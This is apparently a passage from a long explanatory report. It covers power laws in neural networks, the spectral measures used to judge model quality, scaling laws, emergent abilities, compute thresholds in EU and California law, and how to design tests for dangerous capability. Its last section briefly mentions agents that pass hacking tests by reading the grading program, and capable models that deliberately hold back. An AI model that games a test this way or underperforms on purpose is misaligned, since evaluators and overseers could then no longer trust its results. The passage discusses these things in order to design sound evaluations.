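The mathematician Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that such processes have power-law tails under broad conditions. To find the exponent, suppose that the probability of exceeding a large value x is C · x^(−k). After one more step, B hardly matters for values this large, and A·X exceeds x if X exceeds x/A. The new probability is the average of C · (x/A)^(−k) over all values of A, which equals C · x^(−k) times the average of A^k. The distribution stays the same only if

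average of A^k = 1

When ln A is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of A^k is e^(kμ + k²σ²/2). Setting this average to 1 gives k = −2μ/σ². With the values above, k is 0.1/0.04, or 2.5. The share of values above x therefore falls as x^(−2.5) for large x, so alpha is 3.5. The median factor is 0.95, but about 40% of the factors are above 1, and a run of these produces the rare large values. If the standard deviation rises to 0.3, k drops to 1.1 and the tail becomes much heavier.

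### Noise in gradient descent

Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, point out that training can follow the same equation. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few random examples. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w·x. With a learning rate γ, which sets the size of the adjustments, one update on one example is

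w′ = w − γ·(w·x − y)·x = (1 − γx²)·w + γxy

This is Kesten's process with A = 1 − γx² and B = γxy.

Suppose that x² is 1 in nine out of ten examples and 6 in the tenth, and that the values of y contain some bounded noise. With γ = 0.5, A is 0.5 for most examples and −2 for the rest. The sign of A does not matter for the size of w, so k must satisfy 0.9 · 0.5^k + 0.1 · 2^k = 1, which gives k ≈ 3.17. The weight fluctuates with a power-law tail although x has only two possible sizes. With the same data and task but γ = 0.25, A is 0.75 or −0.5, so every step shrinks the old weight and the power law disappears.

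Hodgkinson and Mahoney extend the result to other training methods, including the widely used Adam. They also argue that large fluctuations help training escape poor solutions, which would link heavy tails to quality. But their analysis assumes a constant learning rate, and developers usually lower it during training.

Their result also concerns the size of the weights, whereas WeightWatcher measures the spectrum. The two can differ greatly. If every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix W is 1, the entries don't vary, but one eigenvalue of WᵀW is a million and the other 999 are zero. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) reports that real trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra but not heavy-tailed weights. Kesten's process as currently understood would make both heavy-tailed, so it is probably not the main explanation for the spectra.

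Another explanation is that the network picks up correlations from its training data, many of which have power-law spectra. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept that this matters, but argue that if the data were the only cause, networks of different designs would have similar exponents after training on the same data, and they do not. They propose a random-matrix model in which structure in the network also makes the tail heavier.

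### The case for a link with quality

In October 2026 Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, with Mahoney among the authors, offered a statistical explanation. They start from the Bayesian free energy, which is lower when the features that a network has learned make the correct answers in its training data more probable. Under certain assumptions, including that the network fits its training data perfectly, they can calculate it from the final layer alone, up to terms that are the same for all networks trained on the same data. In its simplest form it is

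constant + ½ · ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean)

For the eigenvalues 9 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 5, the geometric mean is 3 and their ratio is 1.67. If all eigenvalues are equal, the ratio is 1 and the free energy is as low as possible.

Lower free energy correlated with higher accuracy in a large group of image classifiers (rank correlation −0.71), in six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters (−0.66), and in six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters (−0.77). With only six models, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the two results for language models could be due to chance. Larger models in a family also tend to be more accurate, and anyone can look up a model's size.

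The appendix compares free energy with the older measures. All of them should have negative correlations with accuracy if lower values indicate better networks.

| Image classifiers | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older versions of ResNet, VGG and DenseNet | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current versions, without the next two groups | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Models with dropout before the final layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
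| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, and vision transformers are image models designed similarly to language models. Free energy predicts accuracy in only one of the four groups, the one that produced the −0.71. Alpha alone has a correlation with accuracy that has the wrong sign in three groups and is close to zero in the fourth. Weighted alpha predicts accuracy well for the older networks, but its correlation has the wrong sign for the current ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since optimised the published weights so heavily that the old relation no longer holds.

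They also followed individual networks through training and found correlations above 0.9 between free energy and test error. But for image classifiers, this result depended on a constant that they took from the point in training where test error was lowest, which can't be identified without test data. When they calculated the constant from the current weights instead, the correlation was very poor. For language models, the correlation was strong with either choice.

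One of their experiments is a useful null model. They shuffled the labels of all the training images, so that a picture of a cat might have the label "truck", and trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels. No network trained this way can do better than guessing on new images. Yet the family of heavy-tailed curves they use for normal networks still fitted the weights very well, and free energy still tracked the test error once the network had memorised the labels. Free energy could identify the version of this network with the lowest test error, but its absolute value did not separate trained networks from untrained ones. In their theory, an untrained random layer would have the lowest free energy, so the measure only makes sense for networks that already fit their training data.

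### Rescaling the weights

A month later, *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) argued that these measures have no reliable connection with performance. Its first argument is mathematical. Many networks apply a function called ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying all its inputs by ten multiplies its outputs by ten, so someone can multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten without changing what the network computes.

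For example, suppose the small layer with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is followed by a second layer that has a single output with weights (3, −1), and the input is (1, 0).

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (20, 10) and (10, 20) |
| After ReLU | (2, 1) | (20, 10) |
| Second layer | (3, −1) | (0.3, −0.1) |
| Output | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Eigenvalues of the first layer | 9 and 1 | 900 and 100 |

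The two networks give the same output for every input, but the largest eigenvalue of the first layer has grown a hundredfold. So a measure that depends on the size of the eigenvalues can take almost any value for the same layer.

Whether averaging over the layers helps depends on the measure, although Mason-Williams and colleagues say that it does not help. Suppose two large layers have alphas of 3 and 4 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 each. The weighted alpha of the network is (3 · 2 + 4 · 2)/2, or 7. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 changes it to (3 · 4 + 4 · 0)/2, or 6, and using a factor of 1,000 instead changes it to 4. The average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, another measure that Martin and colleagues use, stays at 2 because the two changes cancel out.

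Rescaling does not change alpha either, since alpha depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues. It also leaves free energy in the form above unchanged, because it multiplies both means by the same factor. Rescaling is therefore a strong objection to weighted alpha but not to every measure based on the spectrum.

### Resetting layers

Some layers of a trained network can be reset to their values from before training with little loss of accuracy, and Mason-Williams and colleagues used this to test alpha. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Each of the six layers had an average alpha between 3.8 and 4.8, inside WeightWatcher's range. The researchers then reset one layer at a time. Resetting the fourth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, while resetting the first lowered it by 40. In both cases alpha varied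 widely, and most values were far above 6.

They also replaced the weights in individual layers with new random numbers, which reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The alphas were about the same as after a reset, so they did not show whether the network still worked. In two image classifiers and two versions of the language model GPT-2, the average rank correlation between a randomised layer's alpha and the network's performance was between −0.13 and 0.01.

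A reset layer is untrained, so its bad alpha can reasonably be read as correct for that layer, but a bad alpha need not indicate a bad network. The resets also changed how some of the networks behaved. In Pythia-1B, resetting a layer raised its alpha to between 22 and 29 on average, compared with a mean of 4.8 for the intact model. The model still worked, but its accuracy in predicting text fell from 47.7% to between 33% and 43%, depending on the type of layer.

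An untrained layer can also have a good alpha. Of 10,000 random layers with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, 16.6% had an alpha between 2 and 6. If nearly all trained layers are in this range, such an alpha is about 6 times as likely in a trained layer as in a random one. Several such layers together would be strong evidence of training. But dangerous and harmless models are both trained, so the same observation is about as likely in a dangerous model as in a harmless one.

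In a final experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues forced alpha to stay at 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 throughout training, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy. But the networks with the highest alphas reached 90.2% on handwritten digits, and much simpler methods without hidden layers do about as well, so the experiment leaves open whether alpha matters for harder tasks. In another of their tests, networks that started with an alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn, so the spectrum has some bearing on training.

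The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wilson and colleagues also find that alpha is a poor predictor, and the rescaling argument would explain what they found when they compared old and current weights. Networks trained in similar ways have similar scales, so a measure that depends on scale can rank them correctly until developers change the training method.

### Interpretability scores on untrained networks

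Untrained networks are just as useful for checking measurements of a network's activity. As described in the first section, Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into components, often received similar scores on trained language models and language models with random weights.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen components from each autoencoder. For each component, they gave a language model an explanation, such as a topic the component might respond to, and passages with some tokens marked. The language model then predicted whether the component was active at the marked tokens. They did this for trained models and for three kinds of untrained ones: the original models before training, copies with all weights redrawn at random, and copies that kept only the trained vectors for individual tokens.

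In a control experiment, every token in a trained model received a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores were close to chance. The scores therefore depend on a consistent relation between tokens and activity. A random network also has this consistency, because it always processes the same word in the same way. For example, a component that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays.

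In an earlier study by other researchers, the scores did separate trained from random models, but those models had a single layer. Heap and colleagues found that the scores of trained and random models were especially similar in their larger models, so a score that works on a small network may not work on a large one. Testing how well the models predict text separates the two groups immediately, since the random ones are very bad at it.

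### Average quality and particular abilities

The strongest recent evidence that spectra can predict benchmark scores comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*. They calculated a version of alpha for every weight matrix in 499 open models, then predicted each model's scores from those of the three models with the most similar pattern of alphas. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which the models scored between 23% and 71%, the predictions were off by an average of 1.95 percentage points. A competing method, which uses the models' internal activity on a set of prompts, was off by an average of 3.14 points.

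However, the method may work mainly by recognising related models. Many open models are modified versions of the same few base models, and the same patterns identified the correct base model for 98% of 128 derived models. If a new model's three nearest matches are closely related to it, their scores will usually be similar to its own. The method is therefore useful for estimating the quality of a new variant, but it could work even if alpha itself did not measure quality.

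The patterns also hardly change after the initial training. Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a version with extensive further training, have nearly identical spectra, with an alpha of about 2.85. Models trained further with reinforcement learning, including one for writing code, had a similarity of 0.99 to the originals. Zhang and colleagues consider this stability an advantage because it helps trace where a model came from, but it is a serious drawback for detecting dangerous capability. If someone trained a model further to break into computer systems, its spectrum could remain almost the same as the harmless original's.

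Average quality is still some evidence of danger, because a model that is good at most things is more likely to be good at hacking. But benchmark scores measure average quality more directly. Predictions from spectra were also relatively weaker for more specific abilities. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, their average error was 2.99 points, compared with 1.96 for the method based on internal activity. Calculation Consulting's slides nonetheless present WeightWatcher as a way to measure the truthfulness of base models.

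Preen and Smith related spectra to one specific property, how easily an attacker can find out whether a particular record was in a network's training data. They trained small networks of many shapes and attacked each one using 64 reference networks. The attacks tended to succeed more often on networks with a higher stable rank, which is the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. Stable rank, which does not involve a power law, predicted success better than the usual low-compute indicator, the gap between training and test accuracy.

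They could establish this relation only because they had carried out the attacks. A comparable study of hacking would need models of similar average quality that differ in whether they can break into systems, and researchers would have to test each model directly to find out whether it can.

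## Power laws in training loss and in repeated attempts

Developers of language models plan large training runs using a power law that relates the computing power used for training, or compute, to the model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of q, its loss on that token is −ln q, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/20 would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. Some developers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 20 in this example.

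### The scaling law

The usual formula is

loss = floor + A · C^(−b)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and A is a constant. The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The rest is the reducible loss. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and so removes about 11% of it. Halving it would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

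The exponent depends heavily on whether researchers include the floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its actual size. With a floor, they estimated b at 0.16 for a well-known set of training runs from 2022 and 0.21 for their own small language models. At b = 0.18, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute. A scaling law with a floor curves when both axes are logarithmic, so a perfectly straight line would be a sign of a poor fit.

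The exponent b combines two others. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = floor + P / N^u + Q / D^v

Compute is roughly 6·N·D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. At the best choice, the two reducible terms stay in a fixed proportion, which means that N^u grows in step with D^v. N then grows as C^(v/(u+v)), and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of

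b = u·v / (u + v)

For the runs from 2022, u is 0.347 and v is 0.367, which gives b = 0.178.

The law describes only well-tuned models. Small models are very sensitive to the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not see a reliable scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. When no scaling law appears, the cause may therefore be too little tuning rather than the models themselves.

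### Scaling laws from random walks

A popular explanation for scaling laws is that the training data already contain power laws, such as Zipf's law. Suppose a model needs many separate skills, and the skill of rank k matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−1.5). Suppose also that a model of size n has learned the n most common skills. Its reducible loss then comes from the rarer skills, whose combined share of tokens is proportional to n^(−0.5), so a model four times as large has half the reducible loss.

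Board games provide some evidence for this explanation. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. The frequencies of positions in its games follow Zipf's law, and the program reduces its errors on common positions before rare ones, as the explanation predicts. In the games where larger models did not play better, the frequency curve was unusual, with positions from the end of the game among the most common.

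Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a scaling law needs such data. They created a network of 8,192 nodes with 53,292 random links, which gave each node about 13 neighbours on average. A walker started at a random node and moved to a random neighbour at every step. The list of visited nodes served as the text, with each node as a token. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, to predict the next node. The transformers had only two layers and took in 50 steps at a time.

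These data contain no power law. All nodes are about equally common, and correlations between steps fall exponentially with the distance between them. Even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which neighbour the walker will choose, so the loss has a floor of about 2.6. The loss above this floor still fell as a power of both model size and amount of data, with average exponents of 1.03 and 0.75. The best exponential curves had squared errors about 7 times those of the power laws for model size and 24 times for data.

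Barkeshli and colleagues then used data progressively closer to real language. They first generated text by choosing each token based only on the previous one, with probabilities taken from web pages, and then generated text with one- or two-layer transformers. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer transformers trained on each kind of data.

| Training data | Estimated floor | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
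|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, about 1,000 nodes | Not given | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | Not given | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text based on pairs of tokens | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The floor on the loss falls because real text contains more clues about what comes next. The exponents for model size also fall across the four kinds of text, so the data influence the exponent, even though the loss can follow a power law when the data don't.

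A program can follow a scaling law with data without using a neural network. The obvious way to learn a random walk is to count how often each node follows each other node, and Barkeshli and colleagues show that the reducible loss of this method falls as 1/D. This power law, with an exponent of 1, comes from the ordinary statistics of averaging. In the network of 8,192 nodes, a program that is given the links must estimate about 98,000 independent probabilities. Its reducible loss is about half that number divided by D, which is 0.005 after ten million steps and 0.0005 after a hundred million.

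The experiment shows that a scaling law can arise without power laws in the data, but such power laws may still contribute to the scaling law for language. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might also develop in a neural network's internal activity during training. Their fits are limited because they compared the power law only with an exponential, the exponents changed with the range of the fit, and the random-walk results depended on careful tuning. When they put power laws into the data by using a scale-free network, the results were similar and the fit for model size was slightly worse.

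The random walks are a useful null model for judging danger. A transformer that has learned one perfectly can only predict that walk, yet its training followed a scaling law. A scaling law therefore does not show whether a model has a dangerous capability. The level of the loss is more informative, because predicting human text well requires knowledge of what people write about.

### Why loss does not determine ability

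Many useful tasks require a series of steps that must all be right. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, and cannot correct its mistakes, it gets all 50 steps of a 50-step task right with probability q^50.

| Success per step | Loss per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 60% |
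| 99.9% | 0.001 | 95% |

As accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the model goes from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. If such steps made up one in 10,000 tokens of the test text, this improvement would lower the average loss by only about 0.00001, which is practically undetectable.

Loss can also fall without any improvement in a model's answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and 60% to a wrong one. After more training, the figures are 20% and 50%. The loss on the correct answer has fallen by 30%, from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model still chooses the wrong option.

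Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports a real case of this kind. In OPT models ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, loss on mathematics questions fell by 31% while accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%. On simple arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. But the mathematics result is weak evidence. The models were already old when Marín tested them in January 2024, and their mathematics scores were below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the test or its format. In another experiment in the paper, two of the same models scored 50% and 44% on questions from the same benchmark.

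### The debate on emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. Performance is typically near chance up to some model size and well above it afterwards. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists their examples of multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It also cites a 2022 warning by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous capabilities might appear just as suddenly.

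"Emergent" does not always mean sudden. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that starts from physics, defines an emergent property as one that a whole system has and its parts lack. Under this definition, an ability could emerge gradually. The dispute over language models, though, was mostly about whether the jumps in ability were real.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that sharp jumps in accuracy could be artefacts of scoring. Many benchmarks give a point only if the whole answer is right. Under this rule, a model that gets each step of a 50-step task right 90% of the time scores 0.5%, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time scores 60%. If the score were the share of correct steps, it would rise only from 90% to 99%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that the jumps can disappear when researchers measure loss or the probability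 of each token.

Changing the score makes progress look smoother, but the ability arrives no more gradually for someone who needs all 50 steps to be correct. A computer program with one wrong line, for example, may not run at all. The practical value of the 2023 argument is in forecasting, because researchers who measure single steps as well as complete answers could anticipate an ability that would otherwise appear with little warning.

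Later work found that scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have since observed sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. It says there is still an open question about which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism inside the model.

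Performance on particular tasks is also difficult to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found that performance followed a simple linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. So even when a developer can accurately forecast the next model's loss, forecasts of what the model will be able to do are much less reliable.

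Loss is much more closely connected to ability when models learn from the same data. The 2026 paper on small-scale experiments cites evidence that such models have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their size, design or tokeniser differs. Comparing their losses is therefore reasonable. Comparing models from different developers this way is harder, because each developer chooses its own data. Loss comparisons also don't measure what further training adds.

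### A proposal to limit loss

This limitation became a policy question in late 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use loss as a common measure of progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the proposal as a series of limits that companies would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led an influential 2020 study of scaling laws.

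Loss is a serious candidate for such a measure. OpenAI measures it on internal code kept out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Over a range this wide, models with lower loss were clearly much more capable.

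Within a narrower range, the relation can break down. The loss in question is that of the model after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

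| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their index scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but a lower index score than o1 and o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 6 points per year among models without reasoning training.

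According to oaoage, Kaplan has two further objections. The first is that developers can change the loss through the way they train a model or format the test, and a limit on loss would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The second is that each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.9 at OpenAI does not mean the same thing as 0.9 at Anthropic. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, and both companies favour using it together with other measurements.

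### Repeated attempts

Developers can also use computing power after training, for example by letting a model try the same problem many times. In 2024, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of k. When success is common, this quantity nearly equals the failure rate, so the failure rate also seemed to follow a power law.

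That is surprising, because the failure rate on any single problem should fall much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all k attempts fail is

(1 − p)^k

which is an exponential. At p = 10%, the model still fails after 10 attempts with a probability of 35%, after 50 with 0.5% and after 100 with 0.003%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a 2025 paper, trace the power law to differences between problems. The simplest case is a set in which the success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is then

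∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

with p running from 0 to 1. It is 50% after one attempt, 10% after 9 and 1% after 99. If every problem had a success rate of exactly 50%, the model would also fail half of the time on its first attempt, but only 0.2% of the time after 9 attempts and practically never after 99.

The power law comes from the hardest problems. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most of the problems with a success rate well above 1/k, so the failures come mainly from those with a rate below about 1/k. If success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, these make up about 1/k of the set. More generally, if the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the failure rate falls as k^(−b). With b = 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts reduces the failure rate to a tenth. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild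 conditions, a power law in the number of attempts also requires a distribution of this kind. The power law for avalanche durations among independent neurons came from averaging exponentials in the same way.

They checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from a mathematics benchmark. The failure measure fell exponentially on each problem, as the formula predicts, but followed a power law when averaged over all the problems. Single-attempt success rates were concentrated near zero, and a distribution with a power-law tail at the low end fitted them well.

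The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. If testers removed every problem with a success rate below 1%, the failure rate on the remaining problems after k attempts would be at most 0.99^k, so the power law would eventually disappear even though the model had not changed. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmarks tend to produce power laws because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty. They also suspect selection bias, since researchers are more likely to take an interest in results with striking patterns.

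Knowing the cause also leads to better forecasts. The usual method is to measure the success rate at several values of k and extend a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated the distribution of success rates for single attempts and used it to calculate the success rate for any k. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the usual method's relative error, which is equivalent to needing 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts. On the full data for the Pythia models, the two methods gave similar exponents.

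Such forecasts matter when successes are rare. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts would look impossible in about 90% of tests with 100 attempts, but the model would almost certainly solve it at least once in 10,000. Repeated attempts help only if the correct one can be recognised, which is easy when there is an answer key or a program to run, and much harder when nobody can check the result.

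Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that something similar could explain the scaling law for training. If the loss is a sum of many parts that shrink at different rates, the slowest power law among them will eventually dominate. A single power law would then be visible only at large scales, which would justify the common practice of leaving the smallest models out of the fit. They do not test this hypothesis.

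### Legal thresholds in training compute

Legislators have used training compute to decide which models need closer attention. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore to pose systemic risk. AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* explains that the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches this threshold or the provider reasonably foresees that it will.

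Critics say the threshold is outdated. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that it reflected the technology of 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 delay the rules for many high-risk systems and expand the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, says they rolled back nothing already in force.

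California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, its law on frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) reports. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications. The model must also be general in its output, adaptable to many tasks and trained on broad data. These conditions would exclude a very large transformer that had learned only random walks.

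The main advantage of compute is that developers can calculate it before training begins, without anyone first having to agree on a test of dangerous capability. The formula is 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. More compute lowers loss, and lower loss tends to go with greater general ability, so the models trained with the most compute are a sensible place to start looking for dangerous capability.

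A first filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, as long as most are false alarms. In the invented population of 1,000 systems from the first section, 100 have a capability of concern. Suppose 95 of those 100 and 135 of the other 900 are above the threshold. Evaluators would examine 230 systems instead of 1,000 and miss only five capable ones. Direct tests could then clear many of the 135 false alarms.

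The filter misses more capable systems as training becomes more efficient. If a new method achieves the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a model that used to need 10^26 operations needs only 10^25. If 40 of the 95 capable systems in the example fell below the line as a result, evaluators would miss 45 of the 100 instead of 5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related argument from a member of the evaluation group METR, who prefers loss to compute as a measure because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

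This already seems to be a problem for the higher threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 operations in training, and many of them far less. So a model can be among the most capable in the world without a training run above 10^26 operations. These models may still fall under SB 53, because the law adds later modifications to the total and McCandlish may have counted differently.

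The EU's threshold may soon cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, while California's may miss some that are. Neither threshold includes the computing power that people use on a model after its release, although thousands of attempts can make a rare success likely. Outsiders also depend on developers to disclose how much compute they used. Few companies had publicly disclosed exceeding 10^26 operations, according to a JD Supra commentary on the signing of SB 53.

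Legislators can correct an outdated threshold only if the law includes a way to do so. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill excluded models below the threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's technology department sends the legislature recommended changes once a year.

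## Direct tests of dangerous capability

Compute thresholds only identify which models evaluators should examine. Evaluators can test a model for a dangerous capability by asking it to carry out the dangerous task, or a safe task that closely resembles it. As the first section showed, passing such a test is strong evidence of the capability only if systems that lack it rarely pass.

### Making sure that incapable systems fail

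To test whether an AI agent can break into a company's network, evaluators can put a secret text on one of the inner machines in a copy of a real network. The agent passes if it retrieves the text. Security specialists call this kind of exercise "capture the flag". It is much closer to the real task than a quiz about hacking, which would be a poor test because a model can recall facts about attacks without being able to carry one out.

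The evaluators also have to block easier ways to get the text than exploiting the security flaw. The agent might find a published solution online, guess a weak password or read the answer in the grading program. Evaluators can check for shortcuts they missed by repairing the flaw and running the test again. If an agent still gets the text, a shortcut remains.

Finally, evaluators should run the test on systems known to be incapable, such as much older models or a simple program that tries common passwords. The number of these controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If 20 incapable systems all fail, the true pass rate among such systems could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 failures in a row would have a probability of about 5%. If 80% of capable systems pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass could then be as low as 6. With 60 failures, the upper limit on the pass rate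 drops to 5%, and the ratio is at least 16. The controls have to differ from each other, because 60 copies of the same weak model provide little more evidence than one copy.

### Memorised answers, weak prompting and underperformance

An incapable system may pass a test because it has memorised the answers, and a capable one may fail because the evaluators used it badly or because it held back. The table shows how much these errors affect the results in the invented population from the first section, where 100 of the 1,000 systems are capable.

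| Situation | Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Probability of capability after a pass | Probability of capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% of incapable systems pass from memory | 80 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 23% | 3.1% |
| Half of the capable systems that would pass fail instead | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 47% | 6.6% |

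If a system may have memorised a test's answers, a pass is weaker evidence that it has the dangerous capability, but the meaning of a failure hardly changes. A failure is much less reassuring when capable systems also fail the test, for whatever reason.

A model may have memorised the answers to test questions that were in its training data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' scores. Evaluators can make such changes to check for memorisation, because a model that can do the arithmetic should still solve the problem when the names are different.

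Weak prompting includes unclear instructions, missing tools and too little time. Evaluators can try several set-ups and use the one that works best. They should confirm the result on new tasks, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck.

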